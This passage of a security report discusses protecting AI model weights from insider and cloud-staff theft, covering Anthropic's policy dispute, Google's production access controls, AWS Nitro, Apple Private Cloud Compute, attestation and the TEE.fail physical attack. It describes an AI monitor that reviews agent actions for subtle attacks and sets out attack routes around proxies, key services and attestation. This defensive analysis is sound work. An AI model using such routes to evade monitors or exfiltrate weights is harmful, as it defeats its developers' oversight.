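Claude also runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees can physically reach the machines without Anthropic's approval. In late 2025 an outside critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic wrote that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to steal the weights, the team could get nearly unlimited physical access to a server, alter the access logs and probably extract the weights from memory. The policy's exceptions for the most capable attackers would not apply, because the theft would need neither a government's backing nor a newly discovered software flaw.

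The critic did not expect this to happen, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The main complaint was that a company should follow its safety policy as written.

Two Anthropic employees replied. The company's deputy security chief wrote that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere its models ran, including the cloud, and that Anthropic had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. The other employee argued that the May 2025 amendment put the scenario outside the policy. He counted anyone with authorized access to the weights as an insider, regardless of employer, and said that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside had such access.

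The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The reply also did not cover data center managers, who may be able to reach the machines without being authorized to see the weights. The second employee agreed that the policy should protect against them. He believed that it did, but had not examined all the arrangements with partners himself.

The footnote's wording caused much of the confusion. It refers to access to "systems that process model weights," which a technician who replaces disks could have, but the employee meant authorized access to the weights. He could not explain the wording and said he would push for a clearer version. Anthropic nevertheless used almost the same definition in its February 2026 report and didn't say whether it covers partners' staff.

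The critic has the better argument about what the policy means, since few readers would guess that the chief executive of another company might be an Anthropic insider. Neither side offered decisive evidence on whether cloud staff could take the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including defenses against their own insiders, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments, but it has not published evidence of how well each partner meets these requirements. Another participant in the dispute pointed to Amazon's server design, which is meant to give Amazon's own staff no way into customers' data. If the design works as intended, it protects the weights better than any approval rule Anthropic could impose on Amazon's employees.

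### The price of watching every command

Anthropic could close much of the gap between approving access and checking commands by having a second person inspect everything an engineer does with the weights. During a public discussion of the May 2025 amendment, an outside researcher said a rule like this would badly slow research. In his version, a randomly chosen colleague would check all the code and commands in detail whenever someone worked with the weights in an unusual way. He thought Anthropic's weaker rules were defensible for models that might help make weapons, but inadequate for models that could automate AI research.

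A rough calculation suggests that approving access takes far less staff time than inspecting the work. Suppose 100 researchers each spend two hours a day working directly with weights. If each makes one access request a day and an approver spends three minutes on it, approvals take five hours of staff time a day. If inspecting the work takes as long as doing it, inspection takes 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full time. The inspectors would have to be skilled enough to spot a theft hidden in a long program, and those are usually the people a company most wants doing research.

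Inspection takes much less time if few people need direct access to the weights. A researcher can often send a question to a tool that runs the model and returns only the result. If such tools handled 95% of the work in the example, inspecting the rest would take ten hours a day. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a pilot in which all work with its models, including training, would go through such interfaces. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the pilot was one of several candidate projects, along with continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. In April the company chose two other projects.

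For one of the chosen projects, Anthropic built small prototypes of its main systems as they might look under extreme security precautions, including networks cut off from the internet, and ran work on them to measure the loss of productivity. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the productivity figures.

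Anthropic has accepted major disruption for security before. In an effort that began in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. That disruption was temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. Inspecting every command, by contrast, would slow research for as long as the rule lasted.

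AI reviewers might reduce the human effort that inspection requires. Anthropic has a model that checks samples of what Claude Code does, and in an early test it caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks. It examines the actions of AI agents, so the result may not carry over to a person who knows how the reviewer works. In February it raised about 10,000 flags a week, and a human researcher read only about 20 of the transcripts, after software had filtered and summarized the rest. In the few sessions where someone opens the weights directly, Anthropic could have the model pause any command that copies or exports them, or changes permissions, until a second person has read the command.

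## Google: administration without standing logins, and emergency access

Google has removed most employees' ability to log in to the machines that run its services. It calls these machines and services "production," and site reliability engineers (SREs) do most of the work of keeping them running. Instead of logging in, administrators send individual commands to a program that runs them, and a colleague must approve the risky ones first. This is stricter than Anthropic's published rule, under which a colleague approves access for a limited period but not each command. Google developed these controls for its ordinary products and has since applied some of them to AI hardware.

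### Zero Touch Prod

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) proposes that every change to production be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made by an engineer through an audited break-glass route. The two authors, who worked at Google, presented the rule at a conference as a way to guard against human error and malicious insiders.

Their examples show why the same controls can guard against both mistakes and attacks. One engineer means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but types the name of a busy one. Another writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data, and a mistake in it spreads the damage to every machine. A malicious SRE, or an attacker with an SRE's credentials, could cause the same outages on purpose. In each case, the person must be able to change production immediately and without anyone else's involvement.

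That power becomes more dangerous as a company grows. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that each service needs 14 SREs and that each SRE has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. For one team, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or just under 1.4%. For 100 services, with 1,400 SREs, it is more than 75%. The same arithmetic applies to malicious or hijacked accounts if each one can do serious damage alone.

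Google also studied reports on past outages and estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of those that met its criteria. It expected the savings to be much larger than the cost of adopting the rule. This is Google's estimate for its own project, and the company has published no similar figure for theft or sabotage by insiders.

Automation makes mistakes too, but Czapiński and Wolafka argue that its mistakes are easier to fix, because engineers correct a program once while new people keep joining a team. They also recommend giving each program only the permissions it needs, adding a separate safety check that can block a change (such as stopping a service that still has users), and setting a rate limit so that no program can change all of production at once.

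People always have to do some of the work. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022), whose team runs security services, list the team's methods in order of preference. An engineer may move down the list only when the method above won't work.

| Order | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automation | A program connects newly installed machines to the network |
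| 2 | A guided tool | A tester presses a physical button, then approves a software release |
| 3 | A single command that a colleague approves | An engineer replaces credentials that span several teams' systems |
| 4 | Break-glass access | An engineer changes production directly because the approval system is down |

The team began enforcing this order at the start of 2022, and its use of the third method fell by half from the year before. Nobody on the team could change production alone anymore, except through the emergency route. The engineers considered automating the credential replacement, but that would have saved only a couple of hours a year, so they kept doing it by hand with a colleague's approval. Beekley and Bird cautioned that other teams at Google may work differently.

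### The controls called NoPe

Google groups its limits on human access under the name NoPe, short for "No Persons." Its main public account of them dates from June 2024. They restrict access to production roles, the identities under which Google's programs run. A member of a role can read, change or delete all the data the role owns and run code with its authority. According to Google, NoPe has four parts:

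- Multi-party approval requires a reason and another authorized person's consent. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to a production emergency that is still going on.
- Safe proxies run a limited set of commands for administrators, who therefore don't need to join the role.
- Access on demand makes people eligible for a role without making them members. An approved request gives them membership for a limited time, usually less than a day, much like the temporary grants at OpenAI.
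- Reviewers periodically examine who requested access and why. For the most critical services, a security team checks every grant.

Reviewers look for abuse, but the main goal of the reviews is to make further requests unnecessary. If engineers keep asking for access to clear the same fault, somebody should build a tool that clears it. As a result, grants for the most sensitive roles have become very rare.

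Google applies its strictest settings to what it calls foundational services, such as the systems that manage identities and access. Nobody can access these services alone, even in an emergency, except to restore access when Google is locked out of its own systems. Products such as the Spanner database also use these settings, but other services were still adopting them in 2024.

### Two commands through a safe proxy

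Google describes one safe proxy, called Tool Proxy, in a case study. Administrators at Google do most of their work by typing commands, and adding logging and approval to every tool separately would take a lot of effort. Tool Proxy adds both in one place. The administrator types the usual command with a short prefix that sends it to the proxy.

A harmless command takes only moments to run. Suppose an administrator wants to see how much memory a job is using on Borg, Google's cluster management system. The proxy logs the request and checks it against a policy. If the policy allows the administrator's group to list resource use without approval, the proxy runs the command and returns the output.

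A command to kill the job goes through more steps:

1. The administrator sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy confirms that the administrator belongs to the group that may use the Borg tool.
3. The policy requires approval, so the proxy waits while an approval service notifies the people who can give it. In Google's example, they are the administrators' team leads.
4. A lead reads the request and approves or refuses it.
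5. If the lead approves, the proxy runs the command and returns the output, any error messages and a code that shows whether it worked.

Google configured the servers to refuse administrative commands that arrive by any other route, except in emergencies. Otherwise administrators could simply skip the proxy.

An attacker who controls an administrator's laptop, or a malicious administrator, can therefore run only harmless commands without approval. Approval to kill one job doesn't let them copy a file afterward. This prevents much of the misuse that is still possible when a colleague approves a whole session. But the approver has to understand the command, so if it runs a script called "fix," the approver needs to read the script.

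Approvers can also come under pressure to say yes. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, warns that an engineer may not dare to refuse a manager or somebody standing at their desk. It suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

Another weakness is that the requester and the approver usually have the same type of company computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other. Google addresses this with "three-factor authorization," which requires the requester to also confirm the command on a separate, locked-down phone. Barrett and colleagues point out that this does not stop a malicious insider, who can confirm their own request, so they recommend combining the phone with a second person's approval.

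The proxy is a target, as BeyondTrust's products were. Google argues that an attacker would gain little by taking it over, because the proxy passes on each caller's identity and runs nothing under its own. That is true only if the servers verify the caller's identity themselves. If they accept the proxy's report without checking it, an attacker who controls the proxy could impersonate any administrator and skip the approval step. Google's case study does not make clear whether the servers do this check. An operator copying the design should have each server check signatures from both the requester and the approver.

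### How Google phased out SSH

Google once administered its machines over SSH. Borg made this unnecessary for most employees, but they kept their access because some faults required direct access to a machine, logging in helped engineers learn how the systems worked, and the more advanced tools might not be available in a disaster.

Google first made SSH logins visible and put them under central control with HIBA, its system for authorizing them. *Announcing HIBA* (Google, 2021) explains that the certificate authority adds a "grant" to the user's certificate specifying which machines the user may enter, for example all those in Seattle. Each machine has its own certificate listing its properties, and at login it checks the grant against them. Google can therefore change access rules in one place instead of editing a list of users on every machine.

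Both the machine and a central gateway logged each SSH attempt, and software searched the commands for malicious behavior. Google acknowledges that this detects malicious commands only after they have been run, and that a skilled person can evade it. It therefore removed shells, the sessions in which a person can type any command. Each team's replacement depended on what it had used shells for.

| What the team needs | What it gets |
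|---|---|
| A few known commands, or data in a predictable form | A narrow programming interface that does only those things |
| Commands that nobody can list in advance | A safe proxy, run by a security team, that authorizes and logs each command |
| Debugging of the lowest-level software | A shell, after a colleague approves |
| Rescue from a lockout | A shell without approval, using special keys |

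Google prefers the narrow interfaces because they are the safest and the easiest to audit, but the proxy is more flexible. A small program on each machine accepts commands only from the proxy, which can check a command's exact wording, the reason for it and how often people have run it. When the team's instructions don't cover a fault, an engineer can run an unusual command once a colleague approves it.

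Only a few teams kept approved shells on production machines. Developers can still log in to test machines that run no production services. In February 2025, Google said again that employees have no access to systems by default and that anyone who needs a customer's data must get another person's approval. The company has not published how many people still have shells or how many commands pass through the proxies.

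### Changing the software instead of logging in

Removing logins does not stop an engineer from changing a program that can already read sensitive data, a risk that Anthropic also faces. Google's defense is Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks software before it runs. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, explain that Google created it to stop insiders, and attackers on an employee's computer, from changing production code alone. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a change normally goes through these steps:

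1. At least one other engineer reviews and approves the new code.
2. An isolated system turns the code into a program and signs a record of exactly which source files it used.
3. Somebody submits the program to Borg as a job. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, asks BAB whether the program and its settings meet the policy for that service.
4. If they do, Borg Prime gives the job a certificate with the service's identity. Without this certificate the job does not start.

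The settings need the same review as the code, because changing a destination address can redirect data without altering the program. The policy also counts as code, so an engineer can't loosen it alone. BAB rechecks running jobs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners if a job no longer meets the policy.

BAB and safe proxies depend on each other. Without BAB, an SRE could bypass the proxy by running any program under a service's identity. Czapiński and Wolafka note that BAB alone would not stop the SRE from shutting the service down or bringing back an approved older version with a known security flaw.

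Two dishonest engineers could still approve each other's code, and an honest reviewer can miss a well-hidden theft. Code from outside Google often gets less review. Even so, the method works at large scale. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. At first Google only monitored violations, but its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. It now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start.

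In 2024 Google was beginning to sign its models so that an insider could not alter the weights undetected. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint during long training jobs on shared machines, so that nobody can swap in a corrupted one after an interruption. But checkpoints are huge and slow to sign, so Google's public signing tool does not sign them by default. Signing also does not stop an insider from copying the weights.

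### Software that judges each action

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), Google's newest proposal, describes a system that would decide on every action separately. Fixed rules would set minimum requirements, and AI would then look for risk in what a person or agent is doing. The system could allow the action, refuse it or demand further proof, such as a reason, a manager's approval or a live photograph.

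In one of their scenarios, someone using an experienced administrator's compromised account looks up basic facts about the system that any real administrator would know, then attempts a rapid series of risky operations. The system pauses the operations until the person touches a security key.

Like other security-key checks, this would stop a thief who has only the password, but malware on the administrator's laptop might get past it, and a malicious administrator certainly could. Stopping an insider would require a colleague's approval or cutting off access, and the design permits both.

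Google's *Going Beyond Zero* reports that early internal versions have improved detection of access abuse. But according to InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, called the paper aspirational and noted that Google had not built all the components. Other critics objected that AI decisions are too unpredictable for access control.

That objection is weak where the AI can only add checks to the fixed rules, since a mistake then causes a delay rather than a breach. It is stronger against another idea in the paper, that the AI might one day drop a security-key check when it rates the risk as low, because an attacker who had studied an administrator's habits could imitate them to avoid the check.

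### Emergency access

All these controls add systems that can fail. Joyner, McCune and colleagues, in *Design for Recovery*, write that people must sometimes intervene to restore even the most secure and resilient systems. Google's engineers planned different responses for different failures, each giving up no more control than necessary. Czapiński and Wolafka list them:

- If the approval service fails, the engineer contacts the team that runs it. The engineer can also ask to run the command alone and give a reason, which should normally alert the security staff.
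- If a system that the proxy relies on fails, the proxy's own team can switch it to an emergency mode. It might then store its logs locally until the central log returns.
- If the proxy fails, the engineer can ask for temporary membership in the production group and work directly.

BAB has its own override, an emergency flag that lets an engineer run code nobody has reviewed. BAB then records the reason and a snapshot of the code, and notifies the service's owners and a central security team.

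Google's last resort for getting out of a lockout is a set of SSH keys. Google creates them through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so an attacker on the network can't copy them. One person can use them to open a shell without approval, and Google logs a complete transcript of the session. HIBA's certificates also work when central systems are down.

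Google has not said how many people can use its offline keys. An operator can keep such keys in a safe that takes two people to open, a form of multi-party approval that works even when every computer is down.

Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting break-glass access to the SRE team responsible for the system, monitoring every use and testing the route regularly. They would allow emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security if the system that checks users and devices fails, so a thief in another country could not use the emergency route without getting into the building.

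The design also has to account for someone who causes an emergency on purpose. An attacker who can't get past the approval service might crash it and then use the fallback. A malicious administrator could do the same, and the outage would seem to justify the login. Locally stored logs are also open to tampering during the emergency. A sensible precaution is to have the emergency keys allow repairs to the network, the login system and the approval service, but give no access to the storage that holds model weights. Administrators would then have to restore the normal controls before they could reach the weights.

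Review and practice keep break-glass access from becoming routine or unusable. Some Google teams review the past week's break-glass events at a team meeting. Barrett et al. argue that close teammates can spot even well-disguised abuse, such as someone repeatedly using emergency access to reach something they don't need. A central team separately looks for attacks that spread from one team to another. Beekley and Bird say that someone from outside the team questions every use. Their team also practices the procedure regularly, since people get worse at things they rarely do.

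Google's emergency rules also matter to AI companies that rent its machines. Cloud customers can require Google staff to get their approval before accessing their data. But according to Google, engineers on the approved list can access the data without that approval during an outage. Google logs and audits this access. A developer that stores weights in a rented cloud should find out whether it can still refuse access in an emergency.

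### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook lost its normal access tools and its network at the same time. ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis* puts the worldwide outage at more than seven hours. From outside, it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers at once, according to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*.

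Facebook (2021) explained the cause the next day. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centers, disconnected all of them. A bug kept Facebook's tool for catching mistakes in such commands from stopping it. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, then lost contact with the data centers. They were built to treat this as a sign that they were faulty, so they stopped announcing their location to the internet, and nobody outside could find Facebook's services.

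Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centers in the usual way because the network was down. The separate "out-of-band" network, which exists for such outages, was down too. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where strict security slowed their entry. Once inside, they had to work on routers and other hardware that Facebook had designed to be hard to modify, even with physical access.

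After engineers restored the connection, a sudden surge in power use could still have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes, because individual data centers had cut their use by tens of megawatts. Facebook had practiced bringing back a failed service, data center or region in drills it called "storms," but had never practiced losing the whole backbone. Its engineers restored the load gradually without another major failure.

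The faulty tool was the kind of software check that Zero Touch Prod relies on, so the case shows the danger of trusting one check. Limiting how much of the backbone one command could affect might have contained the damage. The SSH certificates Facebook described in 2016 would not have helped, because login requests couldn't reach the servers.

An operator can prepare for this by keeping network addresses, instructions and repair tools usable without DNS or the login system. The out-of-band network needs its own internet connection and its own way of checking identities. A drill should cut off the main network and the identity provider at the same time, because testing each failure separately would not reveal whether the backup depends on the same equipment.

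Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. The argument is even stronger for a training cluster, because a seven-hour stoppage would have lengthened Reflection's 21.9-day Beam run by about 1.3%, whereas a company can't undo the theft of its weights. The argument is less convincing for machines that serve a model to customers who depend on it.

### Does this suit AI research clusters?

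Google makes an exception for research, saying that reviewing code before it runs does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code." It says it uses other controls instead, but doesn't describe them. A researcher may change a training program many times a day, and waiting for a reviewer each time would slow the work considerably.

Google requires less review for experiments without sensitive data, but runs them on separate machines. Jobs that haven't passed BAB and don't run inside a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can do) may run only on development machines. If such a job exploits a flaw to become root, it can't reach the machines that handle users' data. Sandboxes would allow more sharing of machines, but they can cut efficiency by more than 10%, which is a large loss on expensive AI chips.

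Separation works less well for research on a secret model, because the experimental code needs the weights. A company can let most experiments use small or public models on open machines. Much of the rest could go through restricted interfaces like those in the pilot Anthropic considered. For research that must change or inspect the weights directly, the company has to rely more on limiting outgoing data.

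The other difficulty is that people still have to diagnose new faults. If existing tools had handled 95% of the 103 recoveries in Reflection's run, people would have had to investigate about five. One investigation might take 100 commands. If a colleague took a minute to approve each one while the whole job was stopped, the 6,144 GPUs would lose 10,240 GPU-hours. If 80 of the commands were harmless enough to run without approval, the loss would fall to 2,048 GPU-hours.

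Read-only commands are harder to classify as harmless on a machine running a model, because a command that saves a program's memory to a file for debugging also saves the weights. In ordinary administration, approving read-only commands automatically makes sense because they rarely cause outages. Where weights are present, the proxy needs to treat memory dumps and file reads as risky, and it can cap the output of every other command. With a 10-megabyte cap, stealing a one-terabyte model through the proxy would take 100,000 commands.

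A service that runs a finished model is much easier to operate without logins, since its software changes less often and the tasks repeat. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. Nobody can open a shell on its machines, and Google designed it so that staff can't see users' data even through emergency ("break-glass") access.

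Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 working days reviewing the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines the permissions for administrators. Wider permissions apply while staff repair a machine, before the service loads, and stricter ones apply once the service is running. According to Google, switching to the repair mode requires a fresh installation, so an administrator can't use it to read data from a running service.

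Anderson and colleagues found the permissions reasonable and concluded that users would be well protected from malicious insiders. They did not test whether Google had implemented the two modes as described. They also noted that Google as a whole could still access the data, for instance by making Borg Prime approve altered software.

A research cluster could adopt the repair mode. When a node fails, the operator would remove it from the cluster and erase it before letting an administrator log in as root. The administrator could then replace a faulty chip or test a cable without access to the model weights. This does not work for faults that appear only while the full training job is running, such as the slow data loading on SK Telecom's cluster. For those, the operator still needs a few people with approved shell access, as Google does.

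Most companies are further than Google from administration without standing logins. In the talk *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, Rami, a security engineer who had worked at the design software company Figma, observes that engineers often touch production every day, even at companies with strong security. Google also had a uniform system to build on, with one main code repository and one cluster manager. An AI company that wants to follow Google can start by recording which commands its administrators run, then build tools for the most common ones.

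## AWS Nitro and Apple Private Cloud Compute: servers without an administrator login

Google kept shells for a few teams and a set of offline keys for emergencies. Amazon and Apple have some servers with no general login, even for their most senior administrators during an outage. Amazon's Nitro System underlies the computers it rents out through AWS. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models on personal data from iPhones, iPads and Macs. Both companies wanted to keep customers' data away from their own staff, but the same methods can keep model weights from someone with root on the host.

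### How Nitro removes the host login

A cloud server usually runs several customers' virtual machines on a hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware among them. Traditional hypervisors relied on a full operating system for networking, storage and management, and an administrator with root access to that system could read customers' memory.

AWS moved this work to Nitro Cards, small separate computers in the same case as the server's main board. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the hypervisor that remains on the main board starts and stops virtual machines, divides up memory and processors, and assigns devices such as GPUs. It has no shell, no networking software and no general file system. AWS (2024) notes that Nitro underlies all the virtual servers its rental service, EC2, has launched since the start of 2018.

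One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only link between the server and AWS's management network. It also controls how the server starts:

1. The controller starts from code fixed in its chip and verifies each further piece of its own firmware. If anything has changed, the keys it needs to continue stay locked and the server goes out of service.
2. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip prevents the main processors and the baseboard management controller from starting. It releases them once the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware.
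3. The Nitro Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor onto the main board.

The security chip also sits between the management controller and the main processors, where it blocks unauthorized firmware changes that a bastion would not prevent.

AWS staff who maintain a server send requests through a limited set of administrative APIs. The system authenticates and logs every request, and none of the APIs can reach customer data, according to AWS. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the server's management components only answer commands and never start outgoing connections, so an intruder who took over the hypervisor could not simply connect to an outside machine.

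### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, which later reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, to check these claims. NCC Group published its report the following May. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition, assessed seven claims:

| AWS's claim | Support in the design |
|---|---|
| No employee can log in to a host | Hosts have no shell, and staff have no way to add one |
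| No administrative API can reach customer content | No API reads the content, moves it or weakens its protection |
| No employee can reach content on encrypted storage | The system encrypts it, though customers may still choose unencrypted volumes |
| No employee can read encrypted network traffic | A tamper-resistant chip protects the keys |
| Every API request needs authentication and authorization | Operators use short-lived tokens for specific resources, and quotas limit how many they can affect |
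| The system logs every API request | It also logs failed attempts and watches for suspicious patterns |
| Hosts run only tested, signed software | Only an authorized deployment service can install it |

Redford and Kuan concluded that the Nitro design fully supported all seven claims. They also found that it had no break-glass procedure for bypassing its security in an emergency. In their view, a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

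The review is good evidence about Nitro's design but weak evidence about the machines AWS runs. NCC Group interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read internal documents, but it did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that AWS had built what it described. The review also excluded physical security, the firmware and software on the cards, and the hypervisor, which keeps one customer's memory separate from another's. Wilson (2026) told a conference in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that NCC Group had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims," which is true only of the design.

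AWS has since filled part of this gap. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines and comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. According to Wilson, the proof shows that the engine's code has no memory errors and lets no unauthorized information pass between virtual machines. Proofs of this kind don't cover physical access, such as a technician opening the server's case.

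Nitro's protections also apply to AI hardware. AWS lists its P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU servers and its Trainium and Inferentia servers as covered. Amazon says the infrastructure operator must be unable to access certain data, including model weights. If the design works as AWS describes, it removes much of the risk that Amazon's staff could take Anthropic's weights, but not the risk from physical access.

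### Attestation and confidential computing

Nitro keeps AWS's staff out of the virtual machine, but the customer's administrators can still have root inside it. An AI company that wants to keep its own administrators away from the weights needs attestation, a way for hardware to report which software a machine is running.

As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that stays inside the hardware. A remote service can then check the signature and compare the measurement with a list of approved measurements.

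Confidential computing usually combines attestation with encrypted memory. Intel TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that root on the host can read only ciphertext, and recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to the accelerator. AWS uses the term more broadly, to include Nitro's lack of any host login.

An AI company could use attestation to protect its weights as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a separate key service.
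2. It builds a software image that contains the program for running the model but no SSH or shell, and adds the image's measurement to the approved list.
3. A server starts the image and generates a new key pair. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the new public key.
4. The key service verifies that the report is genuine and recent, and that the measurement is on the list. It encrypts the weights' key so that only this server can read it.
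5. The server decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

A root user on the host can copy the encrypted file or shut the machine down, but can't read the weights. If that person adds a shell to the image, the measurement changes and the key service doesn't release the key.

The next table shows who could read the weights under three arrangements, assuming that the hardware works and nobody tampers with it physically.

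| Arrangement | Root user on the host | Developer's administrator | Someone who controls the approved software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nitro with an ordinary image | No such login exists | Yes | Yes |
| Attested image without a login | No | No | Yes |

AWS has proposed the third arrangement for medical models, in which a publisher could use Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments inside a virtual machine, to let a hospital run its model without being able to copy it. According to a transcript on Zenn, AWS added attestation for whole virtual machines in 2025, which extends this protection to models on GPUs and other accelerators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how customers can build images that shut out their own staff.

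A correct measurement proves that approved software is running, but that software may still be unsafe. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points to the security firm's own attacks on AI software, including one that hides code in a model file and swaps the weights as a program loads them. The program's measurement could remain correct during such an attack. The approved measurements should therefore also cover the model files, or the program should accept only a file format that can't contain code.

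### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple announced PCC in June 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that ordinary cloud services can't reliably limit what administrators do with emergency access while they are using it. An administrator backing up a failing server might accidentally copy personal data, and ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials to gain the same access.

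Apple built Private Cloud Compute's nodes around its own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. It left out remote shells and interactive debugging tools, and nobody can load extra software while a node is running. The nodes also have no general-purpose logging system. Apple's engineers receive only logs and metrics that the company has defined and reviewed in advance, presumably such things as error counts.

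Apple doesn't ask users to take all this on trust. It records the measurement of every production release in a public log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them undetected. The user's device checks the log's contents before sending any data:

1. The device asks PCC for nodes that can handle the request. A load balancer, which spreads work across the nodes, suggests a few without knowing who the user is.
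2. The device verifies each node's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware.
3. It compares the node's attested measurements with the releases in the public log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass both checks can read it.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple says a device that detects inconsistencies may alert its owner. Apple also publishes the software images so outside researchers can look for flaws or hidden functions, and it pays rewards for important findings.

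Some of PCC's protections for users would do little to protect model weights. Apple spreads requests across nodes so that an attacker can't choose whose data to steal. If, for illustration, there were 1,000 nodes and each device encrypted its request for ten of them, an attacker who controlled one node could read about 1% of the requests. But that one node may be enough to steal the weights, if it holds the whole model. Deleting data after each request doesn't protect the weights either, because they have to stay loaded for the next user.

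### Who controls the approved software

Removing the login moves much of an administrator's power to the people who write, approve and sign the software. At AWS, at least one other member of the engineering team and a specially appointed senior engineer review every Nitro change, according to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*. An automated system then tests and signs the new version. People can reach the signing key only through this system, which logs each use. AWS releases updates across its data centers in stages.

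As at Google, two dishonest engineers or an attacker who controls the signing system might still get a backdoor through these reviews. AWS can also replace the hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running. That makes security fixes easy to install, but a malicious update with a valid signature could in principle reach a machine that already has the weights in memory.

Redford and Kuan went further than this evidence allows when they concluded that no malicious operator or Nitro developer could insert unauthorized functions. They argued partly that everyone involved has an incentive to prevent it, but an employee working for a foreign government has a different incentive.

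Apple signs PCC's software and also runs the log, so in principle it could approve a malicious release. The log would keep a permanent record of that release, which is a strong deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the image behind an entry, and researchers then need time to study it, while a thief could copy a model's weights on the first day. Apple also certifies its own hardware, though it has an outside observer monitor the inspections.

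An AI company faces the same problem with its key service. An administrator who can edit the approved list could add an image that includes SSH, start it, receive the key and log in as root. The attack needs no flaw in the hardware and might take only minutes. A safer key service accepts a new measurement only with signatures from two people on different teams, then waits a day before using it to give people time to object. The company also has to remove old releases from the list, since an attacker could restart one with a known flaw to get the key.

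Under these rules, someone who hijacks an administrator's laptop gains little. A malicious engineer can still try to hide a theft inside a genuine update, so the reviewers become the main defense.

### Physical attacks

Memory encryption gives much weaker protection against somebody who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. Intel's and AMD's encryption turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text every time, which helped the researchers recover secret keys.

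Those keys included one that signs attestation reports. An attacker who has it can produce a valid report for a machine with no protection, and a key service would then release the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Weeks earlier, another team had published Battering RAM, which used a $50 device to defeat Intel and AMD protections on the older DDR4 memory. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these out of scope for those protections.

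TEE.fail requires both root on the host and physical access to it. A malicious data center employee might have both, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against such insiders. One successful attack could be enough, because the attacker can reuse the stolen key elsewhere until the manufacturer or the key service revokes it.

Apple planned for physical attacks from the start. It photographs the components of each PCC node in high resolution before sealing the server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and inspects the server again at the data center. These measures make it harder to alter many machines unnoticed. Apple accepts that a skilled attacker might still extract data from a few machines. That risk is tolerable when the data is randomly chosen user requests, but not when it is model weights.

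In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, where it relies on Intel's TDX, the kind of protection that TEE.fail broke. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra defenses. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system, so a key stolen from an unlisted server should not work. For the parts that could leak user data, attestation must also rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who forged Intel's signature would still need to defeat the other vendor's chip. This is a sensible response, but nobody has yet published a test of it against an attacker with a device like the one in TEE.fail.

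### Diagnosing a fault without a shell

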